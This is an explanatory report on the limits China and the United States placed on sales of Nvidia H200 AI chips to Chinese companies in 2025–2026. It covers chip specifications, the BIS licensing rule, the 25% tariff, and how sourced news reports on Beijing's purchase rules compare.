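# China's limits on company purchases of Nvidia H200 chips in 2026

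## What is the H200, and who decides whether China can buy it?

The H200 is a data-centre processor designed by the American company Nvidia and used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The United States restricts its sale to China on national-security grounds. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In mid-January 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that the Chinese government was drafting limits on how many such chips Chinese companies could buy from abroad. By then, those companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. Beijing later let a limited number in, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China.

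Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese side comes from journalists citing unnamed sources, so it matters who reported each claim and whether anyone confirmed it.

### What an AI accelerator does

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An AI accelerator does many thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Its two main parts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, are a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the die that hold the data and feed it in. When the memory is too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle, so buyers look at memory size and bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out) as well as computing speed.

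Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's weights using a huge body of text or other data. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 operations. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, in *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, lists the H200 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chip sustains 40% of that speed, one H200 would need about 800 years to finish the run, and ten thousand would need about a month. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models require tens of thousands of chips. It also says that at this scale, chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data from one another.

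Running a finished model (inference) takes far less computing per answer than training it, but the computing continues for as long as people use the model. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight H200s, which must keep rereading the weights from memory as they produce text. A company with millions of users needs many such sets. According to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200.

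### The H200 beside other chips

Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, nearly double the capacity and 1.4 times the bandwidth of the H100, an earlier chip of the same Hopper generation. Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second, or teraflops (TFLOPS), for 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format, common in AI work), but this assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros in specially arranged data. SemiAnalysis puts the "dense" speed, without sparsity, at 1,979 teraflops, and this is the fair figure for comparisons with other chips.

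The table adds the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to meet US limits on sales to China, with figures from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The figures for Huawei's Ascend 950DT are those the company's Eric Xu announced in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The Blackwell row is less reliable. Its memory and speed come from the-dsvolk's GitHub comparison, where the labels mix dense and sparse numbers. The speed of 4,500 is almost certainly dense, because it is twice the chip's dense 16-bit speed. The bandwidth is Epoch AI's figure for the B300, a later Blackwell chip.

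The last column shows total processing performance (TPP), the measure US export officials use. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so here it is the FP8 speed times eight.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FP8 speed (dense) | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 (Hopper) | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 296 TFLOPS | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1,979 TFLOPS | 15,832 |
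| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 192 GB | about 8 TB/s | 4,500 TFLOPS | 36,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1,000 TFLOPS | 8,000 |

The H20 has nearly as much memory bandwidth as the H200 but only about 15% of its computing speed. It is therefore reasonable for generating text with a trained model, where memory is often the bottleneck, but poor for training. The H200 was a big step up for Chinese companies that could lawfully import only the H20, even though a Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as the H200.

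How the H200 compares with Huawei's best chip depends on the date. When Trump made his announcement in December 2025, Huawei's strongest AI chip was the Ascend 910C. Huawei had promised the newer Ascend 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, and the first computing cluster built on it started up that November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post. On paper, the 950DT matches the H200's memory and has half its computing speed. Epoch AI expects the gap in real use to be wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps more of the chip busy. Huawei now plans to release the next model, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, sooner than it first planned, as Thompson reported in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (2026).

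### How the US controls developed

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, first required a licence to sell China chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 for Chinese buyers. It had the same computing power as the restricted A100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.

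BIS closed that route in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, judged chips mainly on computing power, and set the principal limit at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia then cut computing power instead of link speed. Its H20 has links of 900 gigabytes a second, as the hardware site Guru3D reported, but its TPP is about half the limit. The H200's TPP is more than three times the limit, so it remained off limits to Chinese buyers.

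In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell even the H20 to China, which froze sales and led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge, according to *Nvidia's chips are back in China?* (Carroll, 2026). The Trump administration reversed course in July and had issued licences by August. Nvidia evidently expected customers to return. The German broadcaster DW, in *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, cited a Reuters report that the company had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

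Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he said on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take 25%. He also said that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Xi had responded favourably (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). Blackwell chips remained off limits. Trump promised the same terms to AMD, Intel and other American makers of comparable chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

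The post did not itself license any sales, so Nvidia still needed approval from BIS. Until January 2026, the bureau applied a presumption of denial, meaning it refused applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. It then agreed to review H200 applications case by case.

### Beijing's pressure on Nvidia's customers in 2025

By then Chinese officials had spent months steering companies away from Nvidia. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, or hidden ways to track the chip or switch it off remotely. The state news agency Xinhua reported the summons in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) and linked it to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips.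 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May that would make the Commerce Department require location verification in controlled AI chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or allowed remote control. The summons required Nvidia to answer questions and hand over documents, but it banned nothing, so customers could still buy the chips. Geopolitechs points out in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as an administrative penalty.

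On 12 August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work by either state enterprises or private companies. Tom's Hardware later wrote that many buyers cancelled contracts as a result.

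In September the Financial Times, also citing unnamed people, reported that the CAC had given a blunter order, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The day after Trump's post, Reuters stated as background in *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) that Beijing had told companies not to use US technology, and therefore doubted whether the decision would lead to any sales.

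The H20 was an imperfect guide to what Beijing would do next, though. That chip had little computing power, so Chinese companies would lose much more by giving up the H200, and officials had reason to weigh that loss differently.

### Two permissions for one chip

An H200 can reach a data centre in China only if Washington licenses the export and Beijing separately approves the import. Tom's Hardware described the route the US planned in December. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the seller brings it into the United States for a security review and pays 25% on it there. The seller then exports the chip to an approved Chinese buyer, and it must clear Chinese customs.

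Washington cleared exports of the H200 on 13 January 2026, but Chinese customs authorities told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted to enter the country, according to Reuters reporting that Edwards relayed in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Six months later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, although his bureau had by then approved sales. Quaggin reported the testimony in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

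On the American side one bureau issues the licence. On the Chinese side several bodies reportedly share the decision:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Commerce grant approvals to individual companies. Reuters reported in late January 2026 that they had done so for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the AI developer DeepSeek.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, decides what conditions a buyer must meet.
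- The customs authorities admit the chips at the border or turn them away.
- The CAC raises security objections, as it did over the H20.

The evidence for this division of labour is thin in places. The Reuters story, which The Standard carried as *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*, attributes the ministries' approvals to several unnamed sources and the NDRC's role to only one of them. Neither the two ministries nor the NDRC answered Reuters' questions, according to the same story in the Albany Advertiser. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the time that his company had not heard about the approvals. The trade site All About Industries did relay a separate report consistent with this division, which said that the industry ministry and the NDRC had called the largest private AI companies to a closed meeting right after Trump's announcement.

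Reports from different months also roughly agree on what a buyer has to do. In December 2025 the Financial Times expected companies to submit a request and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, according to Firstpost's *China to keep an eye on what Nvidia sells* (2025). In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that companies had to tell officials how many chips they needed and why, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times.

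Nobody outside the Chinese government has been able to point to a published Chinese rule, whereas ArentFox Schiff can take an American exporter through the BIS conditions one by one. In Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures around the world, the entry *China* dates the Chinese restriction to 14 January 2026 and classes it as specific to particular firms, but lists the type of measure as "Instrument unclear".

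## What did the reports of January 2026 say Beijing was planning?

On Thursday 15 January 2026 Nikkei Asia, a Japanese-owned business publication, reported that China's central government was working on rules for how many advanced AI chips companies could buy from foreign makers such as Nvidia, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters summarised the report the same day, in a story that Business Recorder published as *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). According to Reuters' summary, the rules would probably govern the total volume of cutting-edge chips that local companies could buy, allowing Nvidia some sales rather than banning them outright. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia declined to comment.

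IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips* reports, citing Nikkei Asia's sources, that Beijing could issue the first approvals as early as the end of January. Each buyer would have to explain why it needed the chips, and officials might then decide which companies qualified and how many units they could have. Officials were also meeting often with the big technology groups to learn how they used foreign chips and why Chinese ones could not do the same work. According to MEXC's *China drafts bill to regulate local purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip*, a reposted article, officials asked mostly about inference. That is plausible, because Chinese chips had a better chance of replacing Nvidia's in inference than in training.

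One option under discussion was a purchase ratio, which would tie the number of foreign chips a company could buy to the number of domestic chips it bought. Officials had also asked companies how interested they were in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington had not cleared for export. If that is right, officials were thinking about foreign AI chips in general, not only the H200.

It is unclear whether "total volume" meant a national limit, a separate limit for each company, or both. The Reuters summary reads more like a national limit. The Taiwanese broadcaster TaiwanPlus, in *Beijing Reportedly Drafting Rules for Nvidia H200 Chip Imports*, described rules on which companies could have the chips and how many, which sounds more like company limits.

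The legal form is also uncertain. The MEXC article calls the draft a "bill", which would suggest legislation, but whoever rewrote the news for that article probably introduced the word. Reuters wrote only that the central government was working on rules, and IBTimes UK added that Beijing had announced no final policy.

### Six reports in nine days

Nikkei Asia's report was the last of six that appeared between 7 and 15 January. In order, they described Beijing pausing purchases, preparing to approve them, all but banning them and then deciding to ration them.

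The Information (2026) published the first report, about halted orders, and another on 13 January, which the Reuters reporter Kachwala relayed. Bloomberg published *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, published *China weighs blocking Nvidia H200 chip purchases on geopolitical tensions* (2026), and GDN Online carried the Reuters story about Chinese customs. None of the five outlets named its sources.

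| Date | Outlet | Stated sourcing | What it reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 January | The Information, relayed by Carroll | Two people familiar with the matter | Beijing had asked some technology companies to halt plans to buy the H200 temporarily |
| 8 January | Bloomberg | People familiar with the situation, number not given | Beijing planned to approve some imports for commercial use as soon as that quarter |
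| 13 January | MLex | None stated ("MLex has learned") | Authorities were leaning towards blocking purchases by internet and technology companies |
| 13 January | The Information, relayed by Kachwala | Two people with direct knowledge | Officials had told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research |
| 14 January | Reuters, carried by GDN Online | Three people briefed on the matter | Customs authorities had told customs agents that the H200 could not enter China |
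| 15 January | Nikkei Asia, relayed by Business Recorder | Two people familiar with the matter | The central government was drafting rules on the total volume of advanced chips that companies could buy |

The Information did not name the companies that Beijing had asked to pause on 7 January, or say how widely the request applied. It reported that officials had not yet decided whether to let the chips in, or on what conditions, and did not want companies to stockpile American chips in the meantime. Agarwal (2026) wrote in *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips* that Beijing wanted to keep control over how many foreign chips entered the country. Beijing was therefore already concerned about the number of chips eight days before Nikkei Asia reported a planned limit.

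The same story contained an early version of the purchase ratio. The Information expected Beijing to require purchases of domestic chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes this as a quota system in which H200 buyers would also have to buy a set percentage of Chinese chips.

Bloomberg reported that Beijing would, on security grounds, bar the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from using the H200, much as it had done with Apple devices and with chips from the American company Micron. These organisations could still apply to use it, and officials would consider each application individually. Bloomberg noted that it was unclear how broadly Beijing would define critical infrastructure. Private companies such as Alibaba and Baidu provide computing services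 to many state firms and government agencies, so a broad definition could include some of the most likely buyers.

Chinese officials took a harder line on Tuesday 13 January, the day Washington formally cleared exports. They summoned technology companies to meetings that day and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. The Information's two sources also said officials used the word "necessary". They called the directive deliberately vague and said officials planned more meetings to give it to other companies.

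One of Reuters' sources called the officials' wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now", but added that this might change. Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered existing orders or only new ones. Nvidia's suppliers seem to have taken the instructions seriously. The Financial Times reported later that week that makers of H200 parts had paused production. Suppliers had been working around the clock to prepare for shipments as early as March, according to a Reuters summary on LexisNexis.

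MLex's report is the hardest to assess because it cites no sources. It linked the move towards a block to recent US actions involving Venezuela's leadership, whereas Reuters' sources said the authorities had given no reasons. MLex published at 09:55 GMT on 13 January, before dawn in Washington. If its report was accurate, Chinese officials were already considering a block before the US gave formal clearance later that day, although they had known since Trump's post in December that clearance was likely.

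### Whether the reports contradict each other

On 23 January, Bloomberg reported that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare H200 orders, which it said ran counter to recent reports of a block. Advisor Perspectives carried the story as *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026).

Most of the conflict between the reports arises because they describe different periods. The Information and Reuters described instructions that companies and customs agents had already received. Bloomberg, on 8 January, and Nikkei Asia described what officials intended to allow later. Beijing could turn chips away at the border in mid-January while still planning to admit some by the end of the month.

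The evidence best fits a temporary hold while officials decided how many chips to let in and for whom. The Information described the pause of 7 January in roughly those terms. Later events also support this reading, more strongly than another anonymous source would, because they matched a forecast. Nikkei Asia's sources thought the first approvals could come by the end of January, and Beijing reportedly granted them on about 28 January, the date Global Trade Alert records.

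The reports disagree about who could buy. Bloomberg's sources expected approvals for commercial use. Five days later The Information's sources gave university research as an example of what would qualify, which does not describe an internet company that wants chips to serve its users. Perhaps officials had tightened their position, or perhaps university research was only one example of what they would allow while the hold lasted. The Decoder concluded at the time that the government had put the domestic chip industry ahead of AI developers' access to American processors. The approvals for Alibaba and ByteDance two weeks later showed that this was not settled policy, but it may still describe what officials were inclined to do on 13 January. MLex wrote only that the authorities were "leaning" towards a block, and they could have leaned that way for a few days and then changed their minds.

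There is less evidence that the reports reflected the positions of rival agencies. Reuters identified the customs authorities, but the outlets mostly attributed the plans and instructions to "officials", "authorities" or "the government", so readers cannot match positions to ministries. In the week of 13 January, customs and the officials who met the companies were also both acting to limit purchases. Their instructions were not quite consistent, since customs would have blocked the chips even if a company's purchase was "necessary". But one of Reuters' sources said that officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development, so the inconsistency may only mean that they had not finished working out the rules.

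Some analysts suspected that Beijing was using a bargaining tactic. Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing in April, and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that Beijing was pushing to see what bigger concessions it could get on US technology controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that Beijing thought Washington was desperate to sell AI chips and would offer something in return for import approvals.

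Bargaining could explain the severity and timing of the instructions, but it is a poor explanation for the rest of the plan. Officials who wanted only leverage would have had little reason to ask companies which of their workloads needed foreign chips. The demand that buyers justify their purchases also predated the January dispute. The Financial Times had reported it in December, and according to Invezz's *China signals tougher access to Nvidia AI chips* (2025), the Chinese discussions behind it began before Washington signalled that it might change its policy. A limit that Beijing wanted for domestic reasons could also be useful in negotiations, and the January reports do not rule that out.

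Of these claims, the instruction to buy only when necessary has the best support, because The Information and Reuters each had sources for it, although the same people may have spoken to both. In mid-January, only Nikkei Asia's two sources supported the claim of a volume limit. Bloomberg's sources partly supported it on 23 January, when they said that the three companies were now cleared to discuss details such as how many chips they would need. In July The Information, as relayed by The Straits Times, reported that the government was still working out how many chips to let companies buy. Nikkei Asia therefore seems to have been right that Beijing meant to control the volume, and its timing for the first approvals was correct.

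### What officials and Nvidia said on the record

Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in the United States, responded to the 7 January report without confirming or denying that Beijing had asked companies to pause orders. According to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, Liu said China was "committed to basing its national development on its own strengths" and was willing to cooperate with all parties to keep supply chains stable.

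The ministries that would have known more did not answer reporters. The Ministry of Commerce did not respond to Bloomberg's fax on 8 January. The customs administration, the industry ministry and the NDRC had not responded to Reuters by the time it published its customs story. On 29 January, an AFP reporter asked the Foreign Ministry to confirm that China had approved its first H200 purchases. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the ministry had responded "on multiple occasions" and referred the reporter to the "competent authorities", according to the ministry's transcript. Those were most likely the industry and commerce ministries, neither of which had replied to Reuters when it reported the approvals, in a story on LexisNexis.

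Nvidia said more publicly, but it was in no position to confirm or correct most of what newspapers were reporting about Chinese policy. In the first full week of January, Huang said at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas, that Chinese demand was high and that the company had started up its supply chain for the H200. He did not expect Beijing to announce anything, and told reporters that orders would be the sign of approval: "If the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders." Bloomberg reported that Nvidia executives also indicated at the show that the company had not spoken directly to Beijing about approval and did not know when it might come.

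Nvidia disputed 13 January reports that some Chinese server makers were placing non-refundable orders for the H200, saying it does not take payment for undelivered orders, according to The Decoder. That statement is hard to reconcile with an earlier Reuters report, relayed by Agarwal, that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers to pay in full upfront and would not let them cancel or get a refund.

### Whether a written rule exists

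There is no known published version of the rules Nikkei Asia described. Companies received the instructions described in the January reports at meetings, and Reuters' sources said the authorities had not indicated whether the instructions were a formal ban or a temporary measure.

Beijing had already stopped a sizeable trade in another Nvidia chip without publishing anything. In September 2025, the CAC ordered companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, and Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. Several companies had by then indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

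Informal guidance like this is easy to change. The Decoder suspected that officials left "necessary" undefined so that they could loosen the restriction if Chinese AI models began to fall behind. But companies have nothing in writing to check an order against before they place it.

A written rule might still exist inside the government. On 29 January MLex reported, in *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026), that Beijing had approved the first orders under a mandate that set the ratio of Nvidia's products to domestic chips at 70 to 30. If officials were applying such an exact figure to several companies, someone had probably written it down. But MLex again gave no source, and six days earlier Bloomberg's sources had said that officials would encourage companies to buy some domestic chips but had not set an exact number. Officials could have fixed the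 ratio during those six days, or MLex's figure could have described a proposal or the terms for particular buyers.

Global Trade Alert lists the January approval as a measure in force, of a kind "not elsewhere specified", but its evidence is reports from several news outlets, so the listing does not help to settle the matter.

Later reporting suggests that Beijing was deciding buyer by buyer. In August, chips were arriving under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Officials could have been checking each application against a secret national ceiling or deciding as they went along, and the two would look the same from the outside.

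## What did Washington allow in January 2026, and on what conditions?

Unlike Beijing, Washington published its terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review export license applications, but did not itself license any H200s. BIS released it on 13 January, and it took effect two days later. For chips below two technical limits and bound for users in China or Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must file nine certifications or commit to filing them before the chips ship. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

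### How the H200 passes the two technical tests

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which it exchanges data with all its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The official formula for TPP appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

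TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. For chips that offer sparsity, exporters must use the dense speed.

For the H200 that means 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits, not the advertised 3,958, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. The advertised figure would give 31,664, wrongly putting the H200 over the limit.

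The H200 has about 75% of the total processing performance allowed and, at 4,800 gigabytes a second, about 74% of the memory bandwidth allowed. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

BIS probably set the TPP limit so far above the H200's level to make room for AMD's MI325X, the other chip it named as an example. The tariff that President Trump imposed the same week covers two narrow bands of chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H200 falls in the lower band. The upper band, with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100, presumably includes the AMD chip.

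A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This condition excludes any new model designed for China, as the A800 and H20 were.

### Protecting American customers

Three of the conditions concern supply. The first requires the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer, allowing for normal lead times. This covers orders for all the exporter's advanced chips, so a delay to an American company's Blackwell order would count even if the company had no interest in the H200.

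The exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not divert production capacity at foundries such as TSMC from similar or better chips for US users. Under a strict reading, this is hard to satisfy when production lines are full, because any new batch of H200s displaces other production, though chips already in stock do not.

In a letter that the House Select Committee on China (2026) published on 14 January, its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the supply certification but doubted that exporters could meet it during a memory shortage. The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as some Blackwell chips, and all three leading memory manufacturers had said that the shortage would last through 2026. His objection is reasonable because a memory shortage could delay American orders, even though the rule mentions only foundries and not memory makers.

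The third condition caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS described the cap in its introduction to the rule as a share of product shipped, whereas the regulation measures aggregate total processing performance (TPP). For the H200 alone, both measures give the same limit because every H200 has the same TPP.

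The count of US shipments runs from the day the chip went on sale to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers by then, it could send 300,000 to China. To fill Chinese orders of more than two million, it would need US shipments of over four million. The ceiling on exports to China rises only if US customers keep buying the H200, an ageing chip. Nvidia could not export a chip made only for China under this rule, because there would be no US shipments to count.

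### Controlling who uses the chips

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The deal may not involve companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. None of these parties may use the chips remotely either. Without that rule, a Chinese cloud company could keep the chips in its own building and rent them to the army over a network.

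Much of the remaining paperwork deals with that possibility:

- The buyer must have "Know Your Customer" (KYC) procedures for screening the people who rent its computing power, and the exporter must send BIS a description of them.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are.
- A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
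- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

Finally, before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must check that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. The laboratory may test a sample, which it picks itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

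These tests can show that a chip is an H200, but not who will use it a year later. For that, BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter. The bureau promised to check the certifications routinely by any method it thought appropriate. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Chinese buyers had to accept inspections but did not say whether any had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales.

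### What stayed under a presumption of denial

Faster chips such as Blackwell stayed under the presumption of denial. The H200 qualified for the new review only when shipped from the United States to a user in China or Macau. H200 re-exports from third countries, shipments from abroad and transfers between companies inside China also stayed under the presumption of denial.

The permission did not cover sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave Congress the example of a large Chinese technology company that wanted to build a data centre in Malaysia. He said it could not buy H200s for that, because "You can only import those H200s for facilities in China." His testimony appears in *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), a South China Morning Post report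 carried by The Star.

It is less clear how well the government enforced this part. The law firm Covington (2026) wrote in January that the administration still required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, although it had stopped enforcing a broader worldwide requirement in May 2025. But according to FDD, the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that Chinese firms had been able to buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year. These purchases were presumably for sites outside China, because shipments into the country had needed a licence throughout.

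### The 25% charge and the detour through the United States

On 14 January, Trump signed a proclamation that introduced the government's 25% share as a tariff. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes the 25% tariff on certain advanced chips from the following day. It does so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the H200 and the MI325X.

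Washington can use an import tariff to charge for H200 exports to China only because of the BIS rule. If Nvidia shipped a chip from Taiwan directly to Shanghai, BIS would presume denial of a license because the shipment came from abroad. The chip therefore has to enter the United States for its laboratory test, and the importer owes 25% of its value on arrival.

The proclamation rules out drawback, the duty refund that companies can often claim when they import goods and then re-export them. BIS also requires the test to take place in US "customs territory", which seems to exclude testing in a foreign-trade zone, where companies can hold goods without paying duty.

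Most American buyers pay no tariff, because the proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, research, repairs, startups and public bodies, among other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found it unclear whether the tariff would apply to any chips for domestic use.

The administration took this indirect route because the US Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxing exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Wall Street Journal had pointed out the problem in December, according to heise online's *AI Chips for China*, when officials were looking for a structure that would not look like an export tax.

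The tariff may be a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids, but this is open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exported goods because they burdened exports directly. These chips would probably not enter the United States if BIS did not require them to be tested there, so a court could see the tariff as a tax on goods already on their way abroad. But a court could also see it as an import duty, because it is charged when chips enter the country and would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China.

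A second problem is that the Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS issues licences, bars any fee "in connection with" a licence application. No court seems to have ruled on how broadly that phrase applies. The use of Section 232 is also questionable, because Trump announced the 25% on 8 December, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that was supposed to justify the tariff.

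A court may never rule on this. Nvidia has the most obvious grounds to sue, but if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January, but they asked only to see company records.

### Which conditions could put off buyers, or Beijing

The best evidence concerns customer screening. On 4 February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve a licence for ByteDance. Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions, including the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement as drafted, according to Reuters. The story, which The Standard ran as *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, relied on one unnamed person for the ByteDance details and on three for the wider negotiations over licence terms. Nvidia said it was only an intermediary and that its customers would have to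 comply. It also warned that commercially unworkable conditions would push Chinese demand towards chips from other countries, according to a summary on the aggregator Particle.news.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that Nvidia "must live with" the terms, which his department had worked out with the State Department (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, 2026). He did not deny that there was a dispute.

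The limit on sharing model weights might cause a different problem. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would bar it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s without BIS's approval, because it cannot name every future user in advance. The rule does not address open publication, and no Chinese company is reported to have raised the issue. The list of remote users is also awkward, because a Chinese cloud company would have to tell a US security agency who some of its customers were.

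Sending the chips through an American laboratory could revive Beijing's fear of hidden tracking, which the CAC had raised over the H20. Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, urged companies to be cautious about ordering the H200 and questioned Washington's "true strategic intent", according to The Star. His remarks may reflect that fear, but he was not speaking for the government, and none of the January reports linked Beijing's hold on purchases to the laboratory test.

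The US conditions cannot have been the original cause of that hold, because The Information reported it on 7 January, six days before BIS released the rule. Chinese officials had known since December, however, that a security review and a 25% charge were coming. By April, disagreements over terms in both countries were holding up shipments, sources told Reuters in a story carried by The Standard. Lutnick blamed only Beijing, which he said was trying to keep investment focused on its own industry, but he had an interest in that explanation because his department had written some of the disputed terms.

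### Objections in Congress and the administration's replies

Before the rule was out, a 12 January letter from the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), a Rhode Island Democrat, called the 25% charge "likely illegal" under the ban on licence fees. It added that a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve more chips than is safe. The tariff does not remove that second problem.

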